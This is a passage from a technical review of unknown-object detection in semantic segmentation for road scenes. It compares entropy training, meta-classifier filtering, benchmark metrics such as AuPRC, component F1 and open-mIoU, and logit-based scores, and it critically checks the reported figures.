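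Descriptions of the method differ on which COCO pixels count as unfamiliar. The formula in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* averages ℓ_out over the entire image and needs no labels. Runtas and Petković (2024) repeated the training in *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, but applied ℓ_out only to pixels labelled as unfamiliar objects. Averaging over the entire image would also raise the entropy of the grass or floor around an object, which could matter if that ground resembles something in a street.

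The test images were separate from the training images, but some showed similar objects. Chan and colleagues point out that dogs in the test data share visual features with cats in COCO. Other test objects, such as traffic pylons and pieces of styrofoam, had no similar counterpart in COCO.

### Pixel scores before and after retraining

| Network and test set | AuPRC before | AuPRC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
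|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, LostAndFound | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| DeepLabv3+, 30 public Fishyscapes images | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| DualGCN, LostAndFound | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| DualGCN, 30 public Fishyscapes images | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On LostAndFound, retraining DeepLabv3+ raises the median entropy of OOD pixels from 0.29 to 0.59. For a typical pixel of an unknown object, this is equivalent to going from 2.3 equally likely classes to 5.7. The entropy of road pixels falls slightly. The computing time per image stays at 2.4 seconds.

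Retraining makes the network less accurate on the known classes. Its mIoU on Cityscapes drops from 0.90 to 0.89. Chan and colleagues consider a loss of up to one percentage point acceptable.

The AuPRC of 0.76 comes from a favourable run and is the peak of a curve that tracks the score over the training epochs on the LostAndFound test images themselves. When the team repeated the training with eight random selections of COCO images, AuPRC averaged 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.04. That is still far above 0.46, and some runs did better than the published one. However, mIoU averaged 88.95% in these runs, down from 90.30% before retraining, so the average loss of 1.35 points exceeded the one-point limit.

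The weaker network, DualGCN, lost more accuracy on the known classes, with its mIoU falling from 0.80 to 0.76 after 11 epochs of retraining with λ = 0.25. Its AuPRC on LostAndFound rose to 0.51, higher than the stronger network achieved without retraining, but a four-point drop in mIoU may be too much for a system that also has to recognise pedestrians. With only two networks, it is hard to say whether the larger drop reflects the network's design or the training settings.

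### The choice of training images

Cityscapes already contains objects outside the 19 classes, in the areas that annotators marked as void. Chan and colleagues first tried training on these objects, which would avoid a second collection of images. They applied the same loss to the void pixels, with λ = 0.05, for eight epochs.

The retrained network became better at detecting void objects in unseen Cityscapes images but much worse on LostAndFound, where AuPRC fell from 0.46 to 0.17. Entropy rose on the lost cargo but also on many ordinary pixels, and ordinary pixels vastly outnumber those of the cargo. The team concluded that the void objects are too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes. With COCO images, the same loss function gave an AuPRC of 0.76, so the choice of images appears to account for most of the difference, although λ and the number of epochs also changed.

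A related approach adds a twentieth class to the network and trains it on void pixels. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, this "void classifier" reaches an AuPRC of 0.05 on a version of LostAndFound without people and bicycles, while entropy training reaches 0.78. The chapter cites this result as evidence for using both COCO and entropy, but the two methods differ in their training images and in the quantity they learn, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

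Some COCO images are much more useful than others. Runtas and Petković split the images into subsets by how much of each image the unfamiliar objects fill. They retrained DeepLabv3+ many times on each subset and reported the best model.

| Training images | LostAndFound AuPRC | LostAndFound FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static AuPRC | Fishyscapes Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
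| All suitable COCO images | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Objects fill at most 20% | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Objects fill at least 80% | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The second row comes from an independent repetition of the original experiment, and its AuPRC of 0.75 on LostAndFound is close to the published 0.76. Images almost filled by an object contributed almost nothing to AuPRC. Runtas and Petković suggest that the useful images have clear object borders and clear gaps between objects. Alternatively, these images may help because a small object against a wide background looks more like a crate on a road. The experiment uses the share of the image filled by objects as a rough stand-in for these properties, so it can't distinguish between the explanations.

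### Detection errors after retraining

Chan and colleagues repeated their threshold sweep on LostAndFound with the retrained network, before applying any filter.

| Threshold t | False alarms | Missed objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21,967 | 99 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 8,068 | 191 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1,215 | 415 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 879 | 0.61 |

Retraining often produces more false alarms at the same threshold. At t = 0.5, false alarms increase from 809 to 1,215, while missed objects fall from 662 to 415. Entropy training raises the entropy of some patches of road as well as that of the objects, so anyone who retrains a network has to choose its threshold again.

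A fairer comparison fixes the number of missed objects. At t = 0.6, the retrained network misses 613 objects and raises 327 false alarms. Interpolation between the published counts gives about 1,200 false alarms for the unmodified network at the same number of misses. The advantage is proportionally smaller at low thresholds. At t = 0.3, the retrained network misses 191 objects and raises 8,068 false alarms, while the unmodified network would raise about 11,300 for the same number of misses.

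The large gain in AuPRC did not produce a usable list of objects at low thresholds. At t = 0.3, the retrained network produces 6.7 false segments per image, slightly more than before retraining. The total number of errors is lowest (940) at t = 0.6, where the network misses more than a third of the objects.

### Raising sensitivity first, then filtering

The meta classifier is older than entropy training. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues developed it in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) to find mistakes in ordinary segmentation. A segment is a connected group of pixels with the same class label, such as one predicted car. Their method, MetaSeg, averages the uncertainty over a segment's pixels and predicts whether the segment overlaps a real object of that class at all. It measures uncertainty separately at the boundary and in the interior because uncertainty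 is usually high where two classes meet.

MetaSeg also uses the segment's shape, measured as the ratio of its area to the length of its boundary. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) reports an AUROC of up to 88% for telling false segments from real ones, about ten percentage points more than entropy alone achieves.

*MetaFusion* (2019) used the filter to make a more sensitive detector practical. Networks tend to overlook people in street scenes because people cover far fewer training pixels than road does. Chan's dissertation describes a remedy called the maximum likelihood rule, which picks the class whose typical features best match the pixel, regardless of how common each class is. For example, road might cover 40% of the training pixels and people 1%. If a pixel has a probability of 0.8 for road and 0.1 for person, the standard rule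 labels it "road". The maximum likelihood rule divides each probability by the frequency of its class, which gives 2 for road and 10 for person, so it chooses "person".

The maximum likelihood rule finds more people but also produces false detections. MetaFusion keeps the additional segments only if the meta classifier accepts them. Chan and colleagues used the same two-step approach for unknown objects, but replaced the maximum likelihood rule with entropy training. The first step can produce many false alarms as long as the second removes them.

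### How the meta classifier judges a segment

For unknown objects, the segments come from the OOD mask rather than from the class labels. Chan and colleagues describe each segment with 83 numerical features, all computed from the network's output. These include the averages and variances of the 19 class probabilities and of three uncertainty measures: the normalised entropy, 1 minus the highest probability, and the probability margin. The margin adds the second-highest probability to the second measure, so it is high when the two most likely classes are nearly tied.

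Other features describe the segment's size, its shape and the position of its centre in the image. Another 19 give the share of neighbouring pixels that the network assigns to each class. A false segment along a kerb, for instance, is likely to be long and thin, with road on one side and sidewalk on the other, while a crate is more likely to form a compact patch surrounded by road.

The meta classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s). The weights are fitted to segments that people have labelled as real or false. Chan and colleagues chose this simple model partly because it let them inspect each feature's influence. After entropy training, a segment's average entropy was the most informative feature. For the unmodified network, average entropy ranked seventh and the probability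 of road ranked first.

They tested the model by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting it to all segments except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for every segment. At t = 0.3, its AUROC was 0.985. For the unmodified network, the meta classifier reached 0.974 at the same threshold, while the highest softmax probability alone reached 0.53, barely better than guessing. Once every segment has passed an entropy threshold, a single measure of confidence apparently adds little information, and combining it with shape and surroundings matters much more.

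### The sweep after filtering

| Threshold t | False alarms after filtering | Missed objects after filtering | Found objects that the filter discards | Total errors before filtering | Total errors after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 245 | 302 | 203 | 22,066 | 547 |
| 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 117 | 8,259 | 598 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 447 | 32 | 1,630 | 592 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 881 | 2 | 1,014 | 902 |

Filtering makes the total number of errors far less sensitive to the threshold t at low values of t. Before filtering, there are more than 13 times as many errors at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.5. After filtering, the totals at t = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are all between 547 and 598.

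At t = 0.3, the filter removes 7,778 of the 8,068 false alarms, or 96%, but it discards 117 objects that the mask had found. Raising the threshold to 0.6 instead would remove almost the same number of false alarms, 7,741, but lose 422 objects, more than three times as many as the filter.

The filter can't restore an object that the threshold has removed, because it only classifies segments in the mask. At t = 0.7, even a perfect filter would leave 879 objects undetected. This is a reason to combine the filter with a low threshold.

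However, lowering the threshold t from 0.3 to 0.1 finds 92 more objects before filtering but only six more after it. Most of the extra objects stand out only slightly from the road, and the filter seems unable to distinguish them from uncertain patches of asphalt.

At t = 0.1, the filter removes 99% of the false segments, but the share of road that the mask wrongly covers falls only from 5.2% to 2.7%. Much of the remaining area probably belongs to oversized segments, which the one-pixel matching rule counts as correct. At t = 0.3, the mask wrongly covers 0.06% of the road after filtering.

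The filter also needs a cut-off, the probability at which it discards a segment. Discarding more segments would remove more false alarms but also miss more real objects, so some of the difficulty of choosing t has moved to choosing this cut-off. Chan and colleagues publish only one pair of counts for each value of t, so their results don't show how the errors would change with a different cut-off.

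At t = 0.3, the full method produces about one false segment in every four images, or 2.4 a second for a vehicle processing ten frames a second. The unmodified network without a filter produces 61 a second. The full method still misses nearly a fifth of the objects, but each object is counted again in every test image that shows it, so a car may detect some of the missed objects a few frames later.

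### The claim of 52% fewer errors

Chan and colleagues summarise their results as a 52% reduction in detection errors, from 1,242 with the unmodified network at t = 0.6 to 598 with the full method at t = 0.3. Missed objects fall from 1,084 to 308, but false alarms rise from 158 to 290.

The paper's F1 of 0.69 for this baseline should be about 0.48. The version that Chan and colleagues published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, still gives 0.69 and repeats the 52% claim. The table's F1 of 0.50 for the unmodified network at t = 0.6 after filtering supports the lower figure. With filtering, the network has 132 fewer false alarms and misses only nine more objects, so F1 should rise, and 0.50 is higher than 0.48 but lower than 0.69.

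The wrong F1 value doesn't exaggerate the main claim. By the corrected scores, the best baseline is t = 0.5, and the method reduces errors from 1,471 to 598, or by 59%. The error does affect the paper's other claim, that the method overlooks 70% fewer objects. Compared with t = 0.5, it overlooks 53% fewer, 308 instead of 662.

Most of the reduction comes from the filter. Applied to the unmodified network at t = 0.3, it leaves 412 false alarms and 302 missed objects, a total of 714, which is 43% below 1,242. Retraining alone gives a 24% reduction at its best threshold. With the filter in place, retraining removes another 122 false alarms at t = 0.3 but raises the number of missed objects slightly, from 302 to 308.

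Retraining helps more at higher thresholds. At t = 0.5 with the filter, it reduces missed objects from 686 to 447 and adds 51 false alarms. This leaves 592 errors in total, six fewer than at t = 0.3. The paper's preferred threshold is still t = 0.3 because its F1 is higher (0.82 against 0.80).

### Fitting and testing on the same dataset

The evidence for entropy training is stronger than the evidence for the filter. The retraining used no LostAndFound images, so its gain on that dataset shows that the learned uncertainty carries over to objects from another source. The filter was trained on labelled segments of the LostAndFound test set and then tested on other segments of the same set.

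Leave-one-out testing excludes each tested segment from the fit, but not segments similar to it. LostAndFound consists of video sequences, so the fit will often include the same crate a moment earlier, or the same stain on the same street. The position features could also reflect where the recording team tended to place obstacles. Holding out whole streets would be a harder test and would probably lower the scores, though by how much is unknown.

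Thresholding needs no examples of unknown objects, and entropy training can use ordinary photographs, but the filter needs street images with real obstacles marked. The filter's weights also depend on the network and threshold that produced the segments.

The later chapter *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* tests entropy training on a second set of road obstacles, where the AuPRC is 0.76. But it tests the filter only on LostAndFound, and reports the same counts as before for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. The chapter also notes that the filter produces a mask rather than a score for each pixel. Comparisons based on AuPRC therefore leave it out.

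### A small neural network as the filter

Runtas and Petković replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of features. A long segment might be suspicious beside a sidewalk, for example, but not in the middle of a lane. Their network takes 75 features and has 17,176 parameters, compared with 76 for their logistic regression.

They tested it only at t = 0.7, again by leave-one-out on LostAndFound.

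| Filter at t = 0.7 | AUROC | AuPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, as Chan and colleagues report it | 0.944 | 0.719 |
| Logistic regression, as Runtas and Petković reproduce it | 0.934 | 0.682 |
| Neural network | 0.968 | 0.842 |

These scores measure how well each filter separates false segments from real ones, so they can't be compared with the pixel scores for entropy training. The improvement was most noticeable for segments with very few pixels.

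A better filter could improve the results only slightly at t = 0.7. The retrained network produces only 135 false alarms at that threshold, and the logistic regression reduces them to 21 while discarding two real objects. A perfect filter would lower the total from 902 errors to 879, all of them objects whose entropy is below the threshold. Testing a better filter at t = 0.3 would be much more informative, since the logistic regression leaves 290 false alarms there and discards 117 objects.

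Another concern is that the network probably has many more parameters than segments to learn from, since the original sweep contains 135 false alarms and roughly 780 detected objects at t = 0.7. Runtas and Petković penalised large weights during training, which limits memorisation. But a flexible model can still gain from near-identical segments in neighbouring frames, and leave-one-out testing would not reveal this gain.

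A neural network is harder to inspect than a logistic regression. To see whether it relies on the same information, Runtas and Petković added the features one at a time, starting with those most informative for the logistic regression. The logistic regression's performance stopped improving noticeably after 21 features, and the neural network's performance followed a similar but less steady pattern. They infer that losing interpretability may not be a serious drawback. The result suggests the same features matter to both models, but does not explain how the neural network combines them when it discards a particular object.

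## 2021: benchmarks that compare methods without fixing a threshold in advance

LostAndFound's labels are public, so a team could fit a threshold or a filter to them, intentionally or not, and then report the result as a test score. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark that Chan and colleagues released in 2021, keeps its test labels hidden. Research groups run their detectors on the downloaded images and send the output to a server, which computes the scores for a public ranking.

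### Two test sets with hidden labels

The benchmark has two tracks. RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with 262 OOD components (connected regions of OOD pixels, treated here as objects). The objects include animals, carriages and a jet ski, and range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels. They can appear anywhere in the image, and false alarms count almost everywhere.

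RoadObstacle21 contains 327 images with 388 objects, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues took most of the pictures themselves, in Switzerland and Germany, on surfaces that include gravel, brick and wet asphalt. This track evaluates methods only on the road area. A further 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but the team left them out of its experiments because the domain shift was too large.

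Participants also receive 10 and 30 images with public labels so they can check that their software runs correctly. Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on these images because they cover too few objects and road surfaces. They also warn that researchers may still overfit to the benchmark as a whole, and that a good score does not certify a detector for use on the road.

### Ranking pixels when unknown objects are rare

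Detectors produce scores on different scales. Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1, while a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so a shared threshold of 0.5 can't be used to compare them. AuPRC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the pixels. However, halving all of a network's entropy values would leave its AuPRC unchanged but make its mask at t = 0.5 practically empty.

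AUROC, the measure that Hendrycks and Gimpel used for whole images, also depends only on the order of the scores. Shoeb and colleagues explain that researchers prefer AuPRC for segmentation because the large number of known pixels makes AUROC look good even when the mask is mostly wrong. Suppose that 0.7% of pixels are OOD, as in LostAndFound, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly marking 1% of the known pixels. About 60% of the mask is then ordinary road, even though both rates look almost perfect.

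FPR95 has a similar weakness. If a share π of the pixels is OOD, the precision at the threshold that catches 95% of them is

precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + FPR95 × (1 − π))

The table applies this formula to the two LostAndFound results for entropy from the 2020 paper and to four results from the new benchmark.

| Test set and score | OOD share of evaluated pixels | FPR95 | Precision at that threshold |
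|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, entropy before retraining | 0.7% | 35% | 2% |
| LostAndFound, entropy after retraining | 0.7% | 9% | 7% |
| RoadAnomaly21, maximum softmax | 14% | 72% | 18% |
| RoadAnomaly21, entropy after retraining | 14% | 15% | 52% |
| RoadObstacle21, maximum softmax | 0.3% | 16.6% | 2% |
| RoadObstacle21, entropy after retraining | 0.3% | 0.8% | 27% |

Retraining cuts FPR95 on LostAndFound by almost three-quarters, but 93% of the pixels marked at 95% recall are still road. FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.7% for half of the marked pixels to be correct. On RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects fill much more of the image, an FPR95 of 15% is low enough for half to be correct.

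Rarity also affects how to read AuPRC. A random ranking scores about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. Maximum softmax scores higher on RoadAnomaly21 (28.0%) than on RoadObstacle21 (15.7%), but the first score is about twice chance and the second is about 50 times chance.

Neither measure gives a threshold to use in a vehicle. Both pool the pixels of all images, so large objects dominate the scores. The largest animal or vehicle in RoadAnomaly21 has the same weight as 7,000 of the smallest objects.

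### A threshold chosen with the answers

To count objects, the benchmark needs a mask, which requires a threshold. For each detector and test set, its default procedure uses the hidden labels to find the threshold with the highest pixel F1. In the earlier example of a crate in a patch of 20 pixels, this procedure would choose t = 0.45, which marks three crate pixels and one road pixel for an F1 of 0.75. Finding that value requires knowing which pixels belong to the crate.

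The procedure treats all detectors equally by giving each a favourable threshold. A vehicle could not choose a threshold this way, because it has no labels for the street ahead. Participants may also submit their own masks.

After thresholding, the procedure deletes predicted segments smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues derived these sizes from the smallest labelled objects, so this step also uses knowledge of the test set. But according to their appendix, the smallest objects have 122 and 18 pixels, so the filter would delete them even if they were segmented perfectly.

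The filter greatly reduces false segments on the obstacle track. With trained entropy, it cuts them from 758 to 158 on RoadObstacle21, while the number of missed objects stays at 177. On a version of LostAndFound without people and bicycles, it cuts the false segments of maximum softmax from 31,481 to 602, and only three more of the 1,709 objects are missed. However, maximum softmax already missed 92% of these objects under the benchmark's matching rule, so there were few detected objects for the filter to remove. Trained entropy misses fewer than half of these objects, and the filter cuts its false segments from 2,813 to 598, again with three more objects missed.

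These counts suggest that a minimum segment size, which entropy training's developers decided against in 2020, would have removed false alarms while losing few real objects. The benchmark probably understates that loss, because under its stricter matching a small object that a detector touches with a single pixel counts as missed with or without the filter.

The corresponding figures for RoadAnomaly21 look unreliable because three methods have slightly more false segments with the filter than without it, even though the filter deletes segments and can't create false ones.

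In an appendix, Chan and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters by varying it for six detectors and recording the averaged component F1, an object-level score explained below. For most detectors, the threshold with the best pixel F1 also gave nearly the best object-level score. With a different threshold, trained entropy could have gained up to 2.8 percentage points on RoadAnomaly21. Maximum softmax had the largest gap, 4.1 points on RoadObstacle21, and its best threshold was 0.30 away from the chosen one.

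A gain of 4.1 points would have raised maximum softmax's score from 6.9 to only about 11, so a poor threshold does not explain its poor result. The appendix supports the default procedure as a way to compare detectors. It doesn't measure how much a detector's score drops when its threshold is chosen on different images, because the study evaluated every threshold on the test set.

### Matching segments to objects

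Under the one-pixel rule of the 2020 paper, a segment that touches an object finds it. The new benchmark asks how well the segments cover the object. For each real object, it takes all predicted segments that touch the object and calculates an adjusted intersection over union:

sIoU = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Here k contains the object's pixels, P contains the pixels of all segments that touch it, and A contains the pixels of all other real objects. Removing A prevents a penalty when one segment correctly covers two neighbouring objects. Chan and colleagues argue that identifying the regions a car should avoid matters more than separating the objects in them. For other uses, *OoDIS* (2024) adds labels for individual objects to the benchmark's images.

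A separate measure, positive predictive value (PPV), identifies false alarms. It is the share of a predicted segment's pixels that lie on any real object. An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a required overlap τ, and a predicted segment counts as a false alarm if its PPV is τ or less.

Suppose a crate of 100 pixels lies next to a tyre of 50 pixels. One predicted segment covers 80 pixels of the crate, 30 of the tyre and 40 of the road, and another covers 60 pixels of plain road. The crate's sIoU is 80 / (100 + 40), or 0.57. The tyre's is 30 / (50 + 40), or 0.33. The first segment's PPV is 110 / 150, or 0.73, and the second's is 0.

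| Required overlap τ | Objects found | Objects missed | False segments | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The benchmark repeats this count for 11 values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. In the example, the averaged component F1 is 0.37. The pixel F1 of the same mask is 0.61, and the one-pixel rule would give an object F1 of 0.80.

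### Maximum softmax and trained entropy on both tracks

The benchmark compared 11 methods, 10 of them on both tracks. Its scores are percentages, so an AuPRC of 85.5 corresponds to 0.855 in the earlier tables.

| Measure | RoadAnomaly21, maximum softmax | RoadAnomaly21, trained entropy | RoadObstacle21, maximum softmax | RoadObstacle21, trained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuPRC | 28.0 | 85.5 | 15.7 | 85.1 |
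| Best pixel F1 | 34.2 | 77.4 | 22.5 | 79.6 |
| Averaged component F1 | 5.9 | 34.5 | 6.9 | 54.2 |
| False segments at τ = 0.5 | 714 | 421 | 1,503 | 158 |
| Missed objects at τ = 0.25 | 204 | 85 | 255 | 136 |
| Missed objects at τ = 0.5 | 233 | 115 | 326 | 177 |
| Missed objects at τ = 0.75 | 256 | 163 | 372 | 247 |

Trained entropy had the highest AuPRC and averaged component F1 on both tracks. Robin Chan and Matthias Rottmann helped develop the method and design the benchmark, but the benchmark's scenes are much more varied than those in LostAndFound, so the result is good evidence that entropy training works beyond the dataset on which they first reported it.

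The comparison mixes two changes, because the benchmark did not test the entropy of an unmodified network. Shoeb and colleagues later ran that test on a newer network. On the obstacle track, thresholding its entropy gave an averaged component F1 of 15.0 before retraining and 38.9 after, so most of the advantage probably comes from the retraining.

Object scores are much lower than pixel scores partly because every object counts equally, whatever its size, and detectors do worst on small ones. When Chan and colleagues divided the objects into eight groups by size, the average sIoU rose with size, and most of the objects with no marked pixels were small. A detector that outlines a cow well but misses four distant traffic cones can have an excellent pixel F1 even though it found only one of the five objects.

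False segments also affect the score more when each one counts as a whole error. On RoadAnomaly21, trained entropy finds 147 objects at τ = 0.5 and produces 421 false segments, or about four per image. On RoadObstacle21, it produces about one for every two images. Its AuPRC is almost the same on both tracks, but its object scores differ by 20 points. Much of this difference is probably because RoadObstacle21 excludes everything beside the road from evaluation, so false alarms there don't count.

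A segment that fits an object poorly can count as two errors. If it covers a cow's head and a large piece of meadow, the cow may count as missed and the segment as a false positive. But a detector isn't penalized for breaking an object into fragments, because sIoU combines all the segments that touch the object.

The number of missed objects depends strongly on the required overlap τ. On RoadObstacle21, trained entropy misses 35% of the objects at τ = 0.25 and 64% at τ = 0.75, with the same mask. False segments rise only from 151 to 174, so most of them must lie almost entirely on the road. On the reduced LostAndFound set, trained entropy misses 46% of objects at τ = 0.5. In the 2020 paper, under the one-pixel rule, it missed between 6% and 53% of them, depending on the threshold t. The share of objects a detector misses therefore means little without both the threshold and the matching rule.

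Counting only missed objects can also be misleading. Learned embedding density, another method, estimates how typical a pixel's internal features are of the training data. On RoadObstacle21 it misses 145 objects at τ = 0.25, nearly as few as trained entropy, but it produces 10,972 false segments, or more than 33 per image. Its AuPRC is 0.8.

Even the averaged component F1 is hard to compare across years. On the obstacle track, the review by Shoeb and colleagues gives 48.5 for trained entropy and 6.25 for maximum softmax, compared with 54.2 and 6.9 in 2021. The average sIoU and PPV are essentially unchanged, so the method of averaging F1 over τ may have changed.

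### Measuring the damage to known classes

SegmentMeIfYouCan labels each pixel only as OOD, not OOD or void. It can show that a detector wrongly marks a pedestrian as OOD, but not whether the network would have labelled the pedestrian correctly without the mask. Papers usually report mIoU separately, on images without unknown objects and without applying the mask. The 2020 paper checked how its mask changes the labels on Cityscapes, but only on ordinary street scenes.

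In *DenseHybrid*, Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) propose a measure that combines OOD detection with classification of the known classes. They choose the threshold that catches 95% of OOD pixels and change the label of every marked pixel to "unknown". They then calculate an IoU for each known class, called open-IoU, which counts the detector's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Open-mIoU is the average of these scores over the known classes. With a perfect detector, it would equal ordinary mIoU.

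For example, suppose an image has 1,000 road pixels. The network labels 950 of them correctly and also labels 50 sidewalk pixels as road, so the IoU for road is 950/1,050, or 0.90. If the mask then marks 90 of the correctly labelled road pixels as unknown, the IoU falls to 860/1,050, or 0.82. If the mask also misses two pixels of a crate that the network labels as road, these count as false road pixels and lower the IoU slightly more.

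This measure needs images with labels for all the known classes and for unknown objects. Grcić and colleagues found only one suitable dataset, StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes. They chose the threshold in one simulated town, tested it in another, and then swapped the towns. This is closer to real use than choosing the threshold on the test images, but it still requires labelled unknown objects in the first town.

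With maximum softmax as the detector, the score fell from an mIoU of 65.0 to an open-mIoU of 35.1. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD pixels, maximum softmax wrongly marks about 28% of the known ones. The loss is probably worst for thin or rare classes such as poles, which count as much in the average as road does. The team's own detector, DenseHybrid, started lower, at 63.0, but fell only to 45.8. The network with the best ordinary mIoU in the comparison, 66.6, fell to 33.9 with its dedicated OOD branch. A small loss of ordinary accuracy, such as the one from entropy training, may therefore matter less than the number of correct labels the mask erases.

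*Mask2Anomaly* (2023) adopted the same measure. In 2025, *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, introduced ISSU, a dataset of real images of Indian roads labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes and an additional class for unknown objects. It has 980 separate test images and 1,140 frames from short videos. The unknown objects include tyres, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes, on the road or within two metres of it. Auto-rickshaws are so common on these roads that the annotators marked them as void.

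ISSU reports open-mIoU at two thresholds, one that catches 95% of OOD pixels and one that wrongly marks 5% of known pixels as OOD. The table shows results on the separate test images. UNO, PEBAL and SAFe use predictions for whole regions, while PixOOD scores individual pixels. The last two rows come from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector and training images | AuPRC | FPR95 | mIoU | Open-mIoU, 95% of OOD pixels caught | Open-mIoU, 5% of known pixels marked |
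|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO, Indian roads | 71.4 | 3.0 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| UNO, Cityscapes | 55.5 | 92.9 | 68.1 | 12.0 | 65.6 |
| PixOOD, Cityscapes | 11.4 | 73.7 | 56.3 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| PEBAL, Cityscapes | 48.3 | 64.9 | 57.5 | 34.2 | 55.4 |
| SAFe, Cityscapes | 32.1 | 16.9 | 52.7 | 24.5 | 41.9 |

When both detectors are trained on Cityscapes, UNO's AuPRC is almost five times that of PixOOD, but at 95% recall PixOOD preserves more of the known classes. UNO can catch 79% of OOD pixels while wrongly marking 5% of known ones, which barely affects its labels. To reach 95% recall, it has to mark almost the entire image. AuPRC barely reflects this failure because it averages over all levels of recall. Which detector is better depends on how many unknown objects the vehicle must catch.

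SAFe has by far the lowest FPR95 among the detectors trained on Cityscapes, yet PEBAL has a higher open-mIoU at the same recall, probably because their mistakes fall on different classes. SAFe automatically clears road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, which cover most of a street image, so its remaining false marks must fall on other classes, such as cars, people and poles. Clearing those large areas improves FPR95, which counts pixels, but open-mIoU gives each class equal weight. Neither measure takes into account that losing the label of a pedestrian is presumably worse for a vehicle than losing the label of a patch of sky.

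Open-mIoU can also make a detector look better than it is when the threshold is fixed in advance. Unknown objects cover so few pixels that a mask that flags no pixels would leave the score close to the ordinary mIoU. If a threshold set in one town catches only 60% of OOD pixels in another, open-mIoU may even improve, because the mask removes fewer correct labels. *DriveOSS* (2026), which applies the measure to 3D point clouds, sets the threshold on separate validation data, keeps it fixed for the test, and reports the IoU of the unknown class alongside open-mIoU.

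## 2021 to 2024: replacing entropy with other scores

Entropy training changes the network but still uses entropy as the score. Other researchers argued that the score was the problem, because it is computed after softmax, which discards part of the network's output. Several of their alternatives rank far above plain entropy on later benchmarks, although stronger networks and added training data account for much of the improvement.

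### What softmax leaves out

Logits are the raw class scores that enter softmax. A high logit for a class means that the pixel's features match the pattern the network has learned for that class. Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, adding the same constant to all of them leaves the entropy unchanged.

The table shows four invented pixels for a network with 19 classes.

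| Pixel | Logits | Normalised entropy | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 12 for road, 5 for the other 18 classes | 0.04 | 12 |
| Crate that weakly resembles road | 4 for road, −3 for the other 18 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Kerb | 12 for road and sidewalk, 5 for the other 17 | 0.26 | 12 |
| Equal match with every class | 12 for all 19 | 1.00 | 12 |

Each of the crate's logits is 8 lower than the road's, but its entropy is the same, so no entropy threshold can mark one without the other. A threshold on the highest logit can mark the crate alone, and it also leaves the tie at the kerb unmarked. But it cannot separate the last pixel from clear road, because their highest logits are the same, even though the last pixel's entropy is at the maximum.

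Switching from entropy to a logit-based score helps only if unknown objects tend to lower all the logits. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. The evidence for logit-based scores therefore has to come from experiments.

### Maximum logit

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the highest logit as the score and treating low values as a sign of an unknown object. The argument began with image classifiers that have hundreds of classes. These may divide their probability among several similar-looking classes, so even a familiar picture can have a low maximum softmax. With ten classes, the two scores had almost identical AUROCs, 90.1% for maximum softmax and 90.2% for maximum logit.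 For a network with 365 scene classes, maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%.

Street scenes have far fewer classes, but maximum logit still did better than maximum softmax. With the same network, it raised AuPRC from 6.6% to 10.6% and lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5% on the computer-generated StreetHazards images. On real driving images, with bicycles, motorcycles and trains withheld from training, it lowered FPR95 from 24.5% to 14.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test entropy on these images.

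They suggest that part of the gain comes from class borders. Where road meets sidewalk, neither class has a high probability, but one logit may rise as the other falls, so the highest logit stays about the same. Maximum logit still produced many false alarms along borders, though fewer than maximum softmax did.

### Standardising by class

A single threshold on the highest logit treats classes unequally. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that this logit's typical value varies widely between classes. An unknown object that the network labels "road" can have a higher logit than a train that it correctly labels "train".

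Their remedy uses the training images to calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the highest logit for each predicted class. At a new pixel with highest logit L, the score is

S = (L − μ) / σ

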